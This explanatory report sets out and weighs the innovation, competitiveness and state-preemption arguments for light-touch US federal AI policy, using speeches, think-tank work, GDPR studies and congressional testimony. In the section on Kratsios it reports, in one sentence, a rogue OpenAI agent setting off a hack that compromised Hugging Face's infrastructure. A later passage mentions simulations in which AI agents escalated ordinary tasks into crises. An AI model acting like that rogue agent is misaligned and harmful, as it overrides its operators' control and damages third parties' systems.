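# The innovation and competitiveness case for light-touch federal AI policy

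## What is the case for light-touch federal AI policy, and who makes it?

Since 2025, the Trump administration and some market-oriented think tanks have argued that the United States should regulate artificial intelligence lightly and under one national standard. They say faster innovation and a lead over China benefit the whole country. Critics say the policy serves the technology companies and investors who lobby for it.

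Light-touch policy relies on existing law, sector regulators and voluntary standards, and it avoids requiring licences or government approval before a company releases an AI model. Sector-specific regulation means rules for particular uses of AI, such as medicine or lending, made by the agency that already oversees the field. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Light-touch policy and preemption usually appear together in this debate, but they are separate ideas, because Congress could pass a strict national law that overrides the states or a mild one that leaves state law alone.

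The critics allege what political scientists call regulatory capture, in which an industry shifts public policy to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The complaint crosses party lines. Consumer advocates warned in July 2025 that the administration was letting technology companies write their own rules, Good Morning America (2025) reported. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called stripping states of their power over AI a "subsidy" to Big Tech, according to Fox News.

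### The AI Action Plan

The administration's main policy statement is *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed its introduction with David Sacks, then special adviser for AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser.

They describe AI development as a race. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", they wrote, and will also gain the economic and military benefits. This ecosystem includes American chips, models and applications, and the allies who build on them. They cite the space race as a precedent, but it is a weak one because the Moon landings did not give the United States control of any commercial standard. The introduction has no other support for the claim that the largest ecosystem will set the standards.

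The Plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The infrastructure pillar is largely about faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. The international pillar calls for exporting American AI to allies and tightening controls on the chips that reach rivals. The deregulatory provisions are in the innovation pillar, under the heading "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", which has five recommended actions.

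Three of them concern federal rules:

- Kratsios' office asks businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and then works with the agencies responsible. Kratsios (2026), in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, told a House subcommittee that his office had put out this request in late September 2025.
- The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, goes through the rulebooks of all federal agencies with them and revises or repeals whatever unnecessarily hinders AI. The search extends to guidance documents, memoranda and agreements between agencies.
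- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer protection and competition, reviews every investigation it opened under President Biden, to make sure that none rests on a theory of liability that unduly burdens AI innovation. It also goes back over its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seeks to change or cancel them. This reaches further than the other two, because it can reopen cases that companies have already settled or lost.

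The remaining two concern the states. Agencies that award discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding if the state's rules may make it less effective. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) evaluates whether state AI laws interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. Neither action overrides state law, but the funding condition makes such laws more expensive for the states that pass them, and the FCC review could support a later claim that federal law takes priority. An executive order of December 2025 and several bills in Congress targeted state laws more directly.

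The White House also conceded that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define "prudent", so in practice the budget office and the agencies that control the funding decide which laws qualify.

Under the Plan, the government also funds research into how AI models work internally, publishes guidelines for testing them, and evaluates the most capable ones for national security risks. It buys language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias", and so uses purchasing to impose a condition on content. The White House cited complex regulation, distrust of the technology, and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk as reasons that hospitals and other large organisations have been slow to adopt AI. On that account, too few rules can slow adoption as well as too many,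 and Kratsios has since made this point part of his own argument.

### What Michael Kratsios accepts and rejects

Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*, made a historical case for light-touch policy to a technology audience in Austin that April. "Stagnation was a choice," he said. At the end of 1972 the United States had 30 nuclear plants running, 55 under construction and more than 80 planned or on order; over the past thirty years it had built three reactors and closed ten. He blamed the regulatory regime of the 1970s, which in his account only ever tightened, and he made the same charge about supersonic aircraft, high-speed rail and flying cars. In these industries, a regulator must approve a plant or an aircraft before anyone can use it. The United States has never had such a regime for AI models, so the speech works as a warning about what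 licensing could do, but not as evidence that existing AI rules have done harm.

Kratsios spent a shorter part of the Austin speech on protecting American technology from foreign rivals. He called for strict export controls, rules requiring sellers of advanced technology to know their customers, and closer oversight of foreign research partners. He also wanted government to direct research money more creatively and to become an early customer for American technology. So he objects to rules on what American companies build at home, but he wants firm rules on who abroad gets their technology.

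He does see a need for some domestic rules. At a meeting of G7 technology ministers in Montréal in December 2025, he warned against "undue regulatory burdens" but added that "complete de-regulation" would not bring out the full benefits of AI, Fox News reported. People have to trust the technology before they will use it widely, and he said that policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest are necessary to earn that trust. A month later he told the House subcommittee that innovators need "regulatory clarity and certainty", and that Congress and the executive must provide it together.

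Kratsios (2026) gave the fullest statement of the case in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He said that uncertainty about the rules and a lack of trust hold back the use of AI in America. To build trust, the administration would support legislators as they wrote a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers and families. To reduce uncertainty, he proposed sector-specific regulation with "smart updates to existing frameworks", so that companies could expect future rules to build on current ones.

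"We totally reject global governance of AI," he said in the same speech. He had told Congress in January that the administration was resisting it at the United Nations, the G7 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC. He also rejected policy that concentrates on "safety and speculative risks", arguing that it weakens competition, entrenches dominant companies and shuts out developing countries.

Kratsios gave no test for telling a speculative risk from a real one, and speculative risks can become real. By September 2026, a rogue OpenAI agent had set off a hack that compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). Kratsios also told the Delhi audience that AI governance "must be local" because it has to fit the needs of particular people. He meant that nations should govern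 themselves, but a governor who wants to keep a state AI law could use the same argument against federal preemption.

That September the United States hosted the G20's technology ministers in North Carolina, where Kratsios pressed them to adopt a common text. He said policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". The members unanimously endorsed the resulting nonbinding text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The principles call on governments to apply existing sector rules first, write new ones only for gaps that existing law cannot adequately fill, and count the opportunity cost of delay when weighing a regulation. If a rule delays a drug by two years, for example, it harms people whom nobody can identify. Defenders of light-touch policy hold that regulators routinely leave out such losses, so counting them matters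 to the whole case.

The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) described the principles as a call to avoid new regulatory bodies for AI, but the adopted text contains no such clause. The text repeatedly refers to trustworthy and secure technology and to each country's legal framework, which may help explain why governments with very different AI laws could all endorse it.

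### No "FDA for AI"

Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI until the summer of 2026. In an interview on 3 July he put the position bluntly: "There will not be an FDA for AI." The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Krishnan said a similar agency for AI would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). Only weeks earlier, the government had made Anthropic withdraw a model and OpenAI pause a launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had already described the voluntary testing programme in a June 2026 executive order as licensing in all but name.

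Officials disagree about how much oversight AI needs. At the time of the G20 meeting they were still debating an AI body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation of American stockbrokers. Sacks, by then an outside adviser, opposed it, arguing that "a thicket of laws" already applies to AI, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes the same split a month later in the president's new task force on "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael feared that it would slow development or reduce competition.

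Scott Kupor, a co-chair of the task force, also argued that lawmakers who write detailed rules assume a "static set of knowledge", and that the technology will soon make those rules obsolete. He and other officials would rely on outside audits and direct reports to company boards, which they believe carry consequences under securities law comparable to those of government oversight. President Trump was less specific, calling in September 2026 for leaving AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, 2026, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*).

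### The think tanks

Much of the intellectual groundwork is older than the administration. Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, developed the principle in *Permissionless Innovation*, a 2014 book for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. He holds that new technologies should be allowed by default and harms addressed as they appear. Critics would have to show harm before the government restricts a product, rather than inventors having to show safety first. In the R Street Institute's *Winning the AI Future* (2025), he argued that because nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will turn out well, the right response is to experiment, learn quickly and adapt. He credits this attitude with America's success on the internet in the 1990s, and he sees three things at stake in AI: security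 against China, economic growth, and human flourishing, above all through better treatments for diseases such as cancer.

He denies that the result is a lawless market. The United States has 441 federal agencies, by his count, and those that oversee medicines, securities, aviation, road safety and employment already deal with AI in their own fields.

In his testimony to a House subcommittee that September, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer (2025) distinguished between developing AI and using it. He argued that Congress should override state laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, and state requirements that developers audit their systems for bias in advance. States would keep their general consumer protection and discrimination laws, which they could enforce against anyone who does harm with AI, and would still decide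 how their own police, schools and election offices use it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be responsible for the safety of frontier models, with more money and authority if necessary. Thierer was also open to new federal transparency requirements and tailored liability rules. The R Street version therefore gives government a much larger role than "permissionless" suggests, which makes it harder to dismiss than the slogans.

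The libertarian Cato Institute also dislikes early rules, but it criticizes the administration on civil-liberties grounds. Its scholars praised the White House's proposed national framework for leaving decisions about children's use of AI to parents. They objected to its requirement that services establish their users' ages, which they see as a risk to everyone's privacy and speech. Cato analyst Juan Londono wrote that light-touch policy "does not mean the Trump administration must do nothing"; it means avoiding rigid rules before anyone fully understands AI's benefits. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written after the midterm elections, argued that there was a chance to pass a modest federal law because members of the new Congress wanted heavy regulation and the president could veto it.

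Mercatus is the most academic of the four and specializes in the economics of regulation. The Abundance Institute, the youngest, is a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, mainly AI and energy. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC, leads its AI policy work. He and his colleagues stress that "AI" covers so much software that a law on AI in general comes close to a law on computing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, similarly compared having a single AI regulator to "regulating electricity generation and electric toasters under the same rulebook".

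The same commentary called the innovation part of the White House framework "essentially the blueprint" that free-market advocates had promoted for years. Agreement among these groups should not count as several independent findings, because they draw on a small circle of people. Thierer alone worked at Mercatus, Cato and the Heritage Foundation before R Street, according to the Improve the News Foundation's *Adam Thierer*.

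### The argument in premises

No single defender states the whole argument in one place. Put together from the texts above, it runs as follows.

1. AI can bring very large gains in growth, health and security, and every delay in developing or adopting it forfeits some of them.
2. The United States is in a race, above all with China, and the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and take most of the economic and military advantage.
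3. Light regulation speeds up innovation and adoption, while licences and other requirements before release slow them down.
4. Existing law, sector regulators and voluntary standards can handle most of the harms, so new rules are needed only where someone can show a gap.
5. A patchwork of differing state laws slows AI across the whole country, and one national standard would remove that cost without giving up much protection.
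6. The gains from faster innovation and an American lead reach the public at large, and not mainly the companies and their investors.

Conclusion: the federal government should regulate AI lightly and should override state laws that stand in the way.

Defenders can lose some of these premises and keep part of the conclusion. If state laws cost little, defenders lose the case for preemption but can still argue for light federal regulation. If existing law leaves serious harms uncovered, moving fast has a downside that the argument does not account for. The claim that the gains reach everyone, which is the premise the critics deny, is the least defended in these texts. The Action Plan promises high-paying jobs and a higher standard of living for all Americans, and Thierer points to cures and growth, but neither explains how the gains would be shared.

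## Does lighter regulation help the United States innovate and compete?

Because AI is so new, there is little direct evidence on whether light regulation speeds innovation. Defenders of light regulation instead cite the American internet industry, Europe's weakness in technology and the race with China.

### The internet precedent

Thierer said in his R Street Institute speech that the United States and Europe had roughly equal talent and equally strong companies in the 1990s. Today 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American. The United States also has 75 percent of the world's "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) by value, and Europe has 3 percent. Thierer told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the American internet was largely "born free", and he credits that light-touch policy for the gap.

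The argument from the internet's history rests mainly on three measures from the 1990s. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users post, so a site can accept posts from millions of people without having a lawyer review each one. The Clinton administration's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce said that the private sector should lead and any necessary rules should be minimal, predictable and simple. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities from taxing internet access and from singling out online trade for special taxes.

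Section 230 gives the argument a believable mechanism. A business built on other people's posts takes on more legal risk with every new user, and the law removed most of that risk. But the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 also shielded hosting companies, unless they knew about illegal material and left it up, and it forbade member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. European law on permission and liability was therefore much closer to American law in those years than Thierer's account suggests. Data protection is better evidence for his argument, because Europe had stricter rules from 1995 and advertising based on personal data later paid for much of the American industry.

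American policy was also less hands-off than the phrase "born free" implies. The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for the early network. Federal rules gave start-ups some of their freedom by stopping telephone companies from shutting out independent internet providers.

Section 230 is also an imperfect precedent for AI. It protects companies from liability for material that comes from someone else, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote it, have said that it does not protect what a chatbot writes itself. To repeat the policy of the 1990s, Congress would have to pass a new liability law, not just leave the industry alone. The precedent does show that a huge industry can grow under permissive rules. It is harder to say how much of the growth came from the rules, because American companies also had more venture capital and a large home market with one main language.

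### Europe as an "A-B test"

Kratsios has called the contrast between American and European policy an "A-B test". In an A-B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product, so differences in the results can be attributed to the product. The United States and Europe were not randomly assigned their regulations, and they differ in many other ways, so differences in innovation between them may not be due to regulation.

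The United States and the EU may differ less in regulation than it seems. *EU tech chief* (Axios, 2026) reports that Elon Musk told Kratsios at the G20 technology meeting in September 2026 that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied that the contrast was not so "black and white", because American companies often end up with similar safeguards through state laws and court cases.

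Many economists looking for narrower comparisons study the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, because it had a clear starting date and applied to a whole industry at once.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47.2 percent. Using a model of how users choose apps and developers decide to launch them, they estimated a long-run loss of 32 percent in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay.

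The size of that loss depends on how hard it is to predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. If developers could have predicted success, higher costs would have stopped only the bad apps, and users would have lost little. The similar declines are the best evidence in the GDPR literature for Thierer's view that nobody knows beforehand which experiments will succeed.

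Two Oxford computer scientists, Kollnig and Binns (2022), quickly objected in *Response* that the study had no control group and that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time. The number of apps began to drop almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's App Store, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the following quarters, and it had lost nearly as many beforehand. Total downloads on Google Play rose by about 16 percent over the year.

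The objection badly weakens the figure for disappearing apps. It weakens the figure for new apps less, although Google also tightened its review of new apps in this period. Janßen and colleagues had separate evidence from a survey of 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers come only from developers who stayed in business. They support the claim that the requirements caused a real loss of apps, though probably well short of a third of all apps.

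Investment data allow a better comparison. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the law took effect. A worldwide slump would show up in all three places, so the comparison filters it out. European ventures did fewer deals and raised less money, and the drop was sharpest for young companies, companies that rely on data and companies that sell to consumers.

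Estimates of the drop vary widely. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) cited early results from the same research showing 18 percent fewer deals and over 50 percent less money. AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* reported that the published version found a 36 percent fall relative to start-ups elsewhere.

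The method can also exaggerate the damage. If an investor moves $10 million from Berlin to Boston, the gap between Europe and America widens by $20 million, although Europe has lost only $10 million. Some money probably did move this way. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors made fewer EU deals after the GDPR and turned to ventures closer to home, although part of the decline was in joint deals with European lead investors. In a revised version, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that Americans also led fewer European deals. The lead investor usually vets the company and organises the financing, so European founders may have lost expertise as well as money. Defenders of light-touch policy can cite this shift of investment to America as evidence that a country with lighter rules can attract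 capital from one with heavier rules.

The third study, *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023), examines French labour laws that place extra duties on companies once they reach 50 employees. It found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. When demand for their products rises, these companies also increase innovation less than others, because growth would push them over the threshold. The paper estimates that the rules lower innovation across the economy by about 5.7 percent. An earlier version found that the loss was in minor improvements, not radical inventions. If AI rules had the same effect, the country would lose many small applications but few breakthroughs.

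All three studies suggest that compliance costs reduce some innovation, mostly among small and new companies. None shows that regulation explains why Europe has not produced a company like Google.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks other causes explain most of the gap. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she points to Europe's shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, failure to attract enough skilled immigrants, and single market still split by language and national law. A founder in Lisbon has less venture capital available than one in California, risks more if the company fails, and has to adapt the product for each new country.

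The dates support her explanation, since Google was already 19 years old when the GDPR took effect and the EU did not pass its AI Act until 2024. But regulation is still part of that explanation, because bankruptcy law and differing national rules are regulation too. Her point about the split market also supports one part of the light-touch case. If 27 sets of national rules held back European companies, 50 sets of state rules could hold back American ones.

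The AI Act is too new to provide much evidence for either side. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Even on the original timetable, these duties would have applied for only four months by December 2026. Still, the proposal shows that European officials worry about the cost of their own rules, and Virkkunen told Axios that the EU had to become "easier, simpler, faster" for business.

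### The race with China

David Sacks said in June 2026 that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI, and warned that overregulation could erase that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). A lead that short makes even a modest delay sound dangerous.

The danger depends on the kind of delay. If the government held every new model for 30 days before release, the longest access period that Axios reported for the administration's own voluntary reviews, an eight-month lead in released models would shrink to seven months. It would then stay there, because each later model would also arrive one month late and the company could keep working on its next model during the hold. If rules instead slowed American research itself by 10 percent while China continued at full speed, the United States would lose 1.2 months of its lead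 every year, and an eight-month lead would be gone in less than seven years. Sacks' warning therefore applies much more strongly to rules that slow research than to a short check before release.

Both calculations assume that China's progress does not depend on America's, but Kratsios himself suggests that it does. He said in Delhi that when competitors claim breakthroughs, American companies recognise "the tell-tale signs of American innovation". If Chinese developers learn from American models, delaying an American release gives them less to copy and so partly delays them too.

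Estimates of the lead are rough. In June 2025 Sacks had put Chinese models only "three to six months behind", according to PolitiFact's *Trump says the US leads China by a lot in AI*. If both of his estimates are right, the lead grew in a year when states were still passing AI laws, but federal policy was also loosening, so he could credit deregulation. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at seven months, according to Mahmood (2026) in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. That period includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety and its repeal.

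Computing power better explains the size of the lead. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party traced China's "lagging model capabilities" to its weakness in chipmaking equipment, which leaves its developers with weaker chips and a dependence on foreign cloud computing. But PolitiFact counted power generation among the areas where China is a formidable competitor.

Sacks also saw a bigger American advantage in hardware than in models, telling Fox Business in June 2025 that Nvidia was one and a half to two years ahead of Huawei. In June 2026, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, gave Senate committee testimony that was mainly about export controls, which he said were important to preserving the American advantage. Export controls are a strict form of regulation, but they may protect the American lead.

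If AI progress depends mainly on chips and electricity, the deregulation that matters most for competitiveness is faster permitting for power plants and data centres, which the Action Plan also promises. Rules on how companies test their models matter less, unless they are burdensome enough to slow research.

China also regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Under national rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The chatbot's answers must uphold "core socialist values", and since September 2025 AI-generated content has had to carry a label. The 2023 rules exempt research and products that the public cannot use. China has stayed within months of the United States while requiring something close to the licences that American officials reject.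 Defenders of light regulation can answer, perhaps correctly, that China would be even closer without these rules, but it is still a poor example of a country that gets ahead by regulating less.

The country with the best models may also not win the most users. *America's AI Action Plan* aims for the United States to have the largest AI ecosystem, but Chinese companies are competing for that position on price. At least seven Chinese developers now offer capable models that anyone can download, at prices meant to undercut American rivals, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee in April that Beijing mainly wants to use AI across the economy and that artificial general intelligence is not its goal. If he is right, the race depends heavily on which country uses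 AI best.

### Adoption

The administration partly agrees. In his Delhi speech, Kratsios called adoption "the critical bottleneck." Investment is not the bottleneck. He said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, about three times the cost of putting Americans on the Moon.

Spending on that scale raises GDP while the construction lasts. In an August 2025 R Street Institute speech, Thierer said that growth that year would be two percentage points lower without AI investment. Any such estimate has to exclude imported equipment. When a company buys a server made in Taiwan, the purchase counts as American investment but doesn't raise GDP, because imports are subtracted.

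Most of the promised benefit should come from hospitals, banks and factories using AI to become more productive. If they are slow to adopt it, the reasons for the delay matter more to the case for light-touch regulation than another record year of AI infrastructure construction.

The Action Plan attributes slow adoption partly to distrust and missing standards. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool wants to know how well it works and who is liable if it misses a tumour. If no rule or standard answers these questions, the hospital may wait. A clear rule could speed up its decision, but the hospital might not adopt the tool at all if it had to follow many overlapping rules.

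Witnesses before Congress disagree about which effect is more common. Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, a nonprofit that promotes responsible AI, told a House panel in September 2026 that effective governance does not slow innovation (Revell, 2026, *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel*). She described simulations in which ordinary uses of AI agents escalated into crises. These are a reason to govern AI, but they do not measure how governance affects innovation. A year earlier, Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association told another House hearing that "overly prescriptive rules" restrict innovation, MeriTalk reported. The two statements are compatible, because whether people call a rule "effective" or "overly prescriptive" depends largely on whether it stifles useful products.

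The GDPR partly tests the idea that rules attract users by building trust, since its preamble lists trust in the digital economy as one of its aims. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after 2018, although that trend had begun earlier. Their model still predicts a long-run fall of about 31 percent in total app use, so any gain in trust was too small to make up for the apps lost under the regulation. But hospitals buy diagnostic tools only after lawyers and insurers have reviewed them, so they have far more to gain from a rule that settles who is liable than people who download apps on impulse do.

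## Do differing state laws hold AI back?

A hospital group with sites in several states may have to follow a different AI rule in each one, and so may the company that sells it a diagnostic tool. Supporters of preemption say this patchwork slows AI across the country.

### The patchwork argument

Frazier and Thierer (2025) argue in *1,000 AI Bills* that differing state laws hold AI back. They counted 1,000 AI bills introduced by American legislators in just over four months, the vast majority of them state bills. Some defined "artificial intelligence" differently, many used open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk", and they divided duties between "developers", "deployers" and "distributors" in conflicting ways. A company that sells hiring software might be a developer in one state and a distributor in the next, and would have to pay a lawyer to determine its status in each.

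Duties could also accumulate across states. The version of New York's RAISE Act then before the legislature would have required an outside audit of each large AI laboratory every year. If a handful of states passed their own versions, a laboratory might need several auditors, each measuring something different.

Frazier and Thierer expected small companies to suffer most, and some Democrats shared their worry. In 2024, Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, a broad law against discrimination by automated systems, but warned that a patchwork of such laws would create "a complex compliance regime" and deter competition. He asked Congress to override state laws like Colorado's.

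In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer also argued that companies would end up following the strictest large state's rules everywhere. California had almost 50 AI bills pending at the time, and New York had more than 130. But if every company follows California's rule nationwide, each has one rule to follow instead of fifty. The remaining objection is that Americans in other states had no vote on that rule, and the harm depends on how good or bad the rule is.

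At the same hearing, Frazier (2025) made this objection on constitutional grounds in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*. He argued that a state's authority ends at its border, however large or rich the state is. A laboratory cannot afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's rule about training changes the model that people in other states get. Like Thierer, he would therefore leave the development of frontier models to Congress and the use of AI to the states.

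The main precedent is awkward for Frazier's argument. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although farmers in other states raise almost all the pork Californians eat. Frazier replies that "a pig is a pig", whereas a model trained under one state's rules is a different product. That is a good answer for laws that dictate how to train a model, but not for laws that make a company publish a safety plan or report an accident, because the company can do both without changing the model.

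### A worked example

Suppose learning and following one state's AI law costs a company $100,000 a year, whatever its size. A startup has ten employees and a budget of $2 million, and a large laboratory has a budget of $10 billion. These numbers are invented.

| Laws in force | Cost to the startup | Cost to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| One national law | $100,000 (5% of budget) | $100,000 (0.001%) |
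| Five state laws with nothing in common | $500,000 (25%) | $500,000 (0.005%) |
| Five state laws that share 80% of the work | $180,000 (9%) | $180,000 (0.0018%) |
| Five state laws for the largest developers only | $0 | $500,000 (0.005%) |

The laboratory's real costs would be higher, because it has more products and more to report. But even at a hundred times these figures, complying with five unrelated laws would take only 0.5 percent of its budget. Frazier and Thierer are right that a fixed cost falls hardest on small companies.

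The patchwork's cost is the difference between what a company spends complying with several state laws and what it would spend complying with one national law. Replacing five unrelated state laws with one national law would save the startup $400,000, but if the five laws mostly overlap, it would save only $80,000. A national law that cost $500,000 to follow would save nothing.

If a state law covers only the largest developers, a small startup has no compliance costs under it. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a scale that only a few companies have reached. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for handling catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

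Thresholds can discourage companies from growing, as French labour rules do at 50 employees. A company that can pay for such a training run is unlikely to give up growth to avoid writing a safety plan. Small companies could still be harmed indirectly if laboratories passed on their costs or delayed their models.

### How large is the patchwork?

States pass far fewer AI laws than the number of bills suggests. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, about 12 percent. The count comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, and appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA campaigns against state AI bills, so it has no motive to understate the count. Some AI bills also cost companies nothing. Frazier and Thierer themselves praised bills to study how government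 uses AI and a Montana law that protects the public's access to computing power.

Few of the laws govern how companies build models. In June 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a list of state laws that her draft federal bill would displace. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the list named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law on watermarks.

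California's and New York's frontier laws are also much alike. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Both laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York allows 72 hours for a report and California normally allows 15 days, and the reports go to different agencies. A developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline and sending two reports. Frontier laws therefore look like the overlapping laws in the example, though they would differ more if a state added its own compulsory audits.

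State laws differ more on automated decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. California's new rules and Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act both take effect on 1 January 2027, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that they have "vastly different thresholds". One state's law may therefore cover a hiring tool that the other's does not. These laws apply to ordinary employers and lenders as well as the companies that supply their tools, so the worry about small businesses is much more realistic here.

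The burden on small companies is the most persuasive part of the argument for preemption, and it comes mainly from laws on the use of AI. Yet Thierer's first priority is to override state laws on frontier models, and Trahan's draft would override laws on development while leaving laws on use alone. Some small developers would benefit from Trahan's draft, because California's training-data law has no size threshold, but most of the relief would go to large laboratories.

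There are few good measurements of the cost. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly the whole estimate depends on the disputed assumption that state laws slow adoption. Opponents of preemption have no measurement showing that the cost is low, either. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost.

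### The case for leaving the states alone

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, opposed Thierer and Frazier at the September 2025 hearing. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, Richards (2025) argued that states have written most of the sensible technology law of the past thirty years, including the first rules on website privacy policies, data breaches and facial recognition. He thinks these laws helped the industry, because people would not have typed their card numbers into websites they didn't trust.

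All fifty states have their own laws on when a company must tell customers about a data breach, and American technology companies have grown enormous while following them. This counts against the claim that differing state laws cripple a technology industry. But the argument has the same weakness as the one that credits light regulation for the internet boom, because the industry might have grown anyway.

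Richards also warned that AI is becoming part of nearly every computer system, so a ban on state AI regulation could stop states from regulating almost anything people do with a computer. This is a serious objection to a broad moratorium, but it has less force against a federal law that covers only frontier models.

Richards quoted Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state may serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Thierer and Frazier argue that this condition doesn't hold for AI, because California's experiments affect the whole country. If they are right, Richards needs to show that the effects on other states are worth tolerating. That is fairly easy for disclosure laws, since other states can read the safety plans too.

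Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who once worked at Google, has tried to run such an experiment. His HB 286 would have required the largest developers, defined by the same computing and revenue thresholds as in SB 53, to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but never became law. Fiefia later won a primary against a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

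Fiefia debated preemption on 1 December 2026 with Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that all three wanted more oversight of AI. Fiefia would have the federal government handle the catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Much of his own bill would fall to Congress under that division, but he says states have acted because Congress has not. He also objected to a proposed three-year block on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

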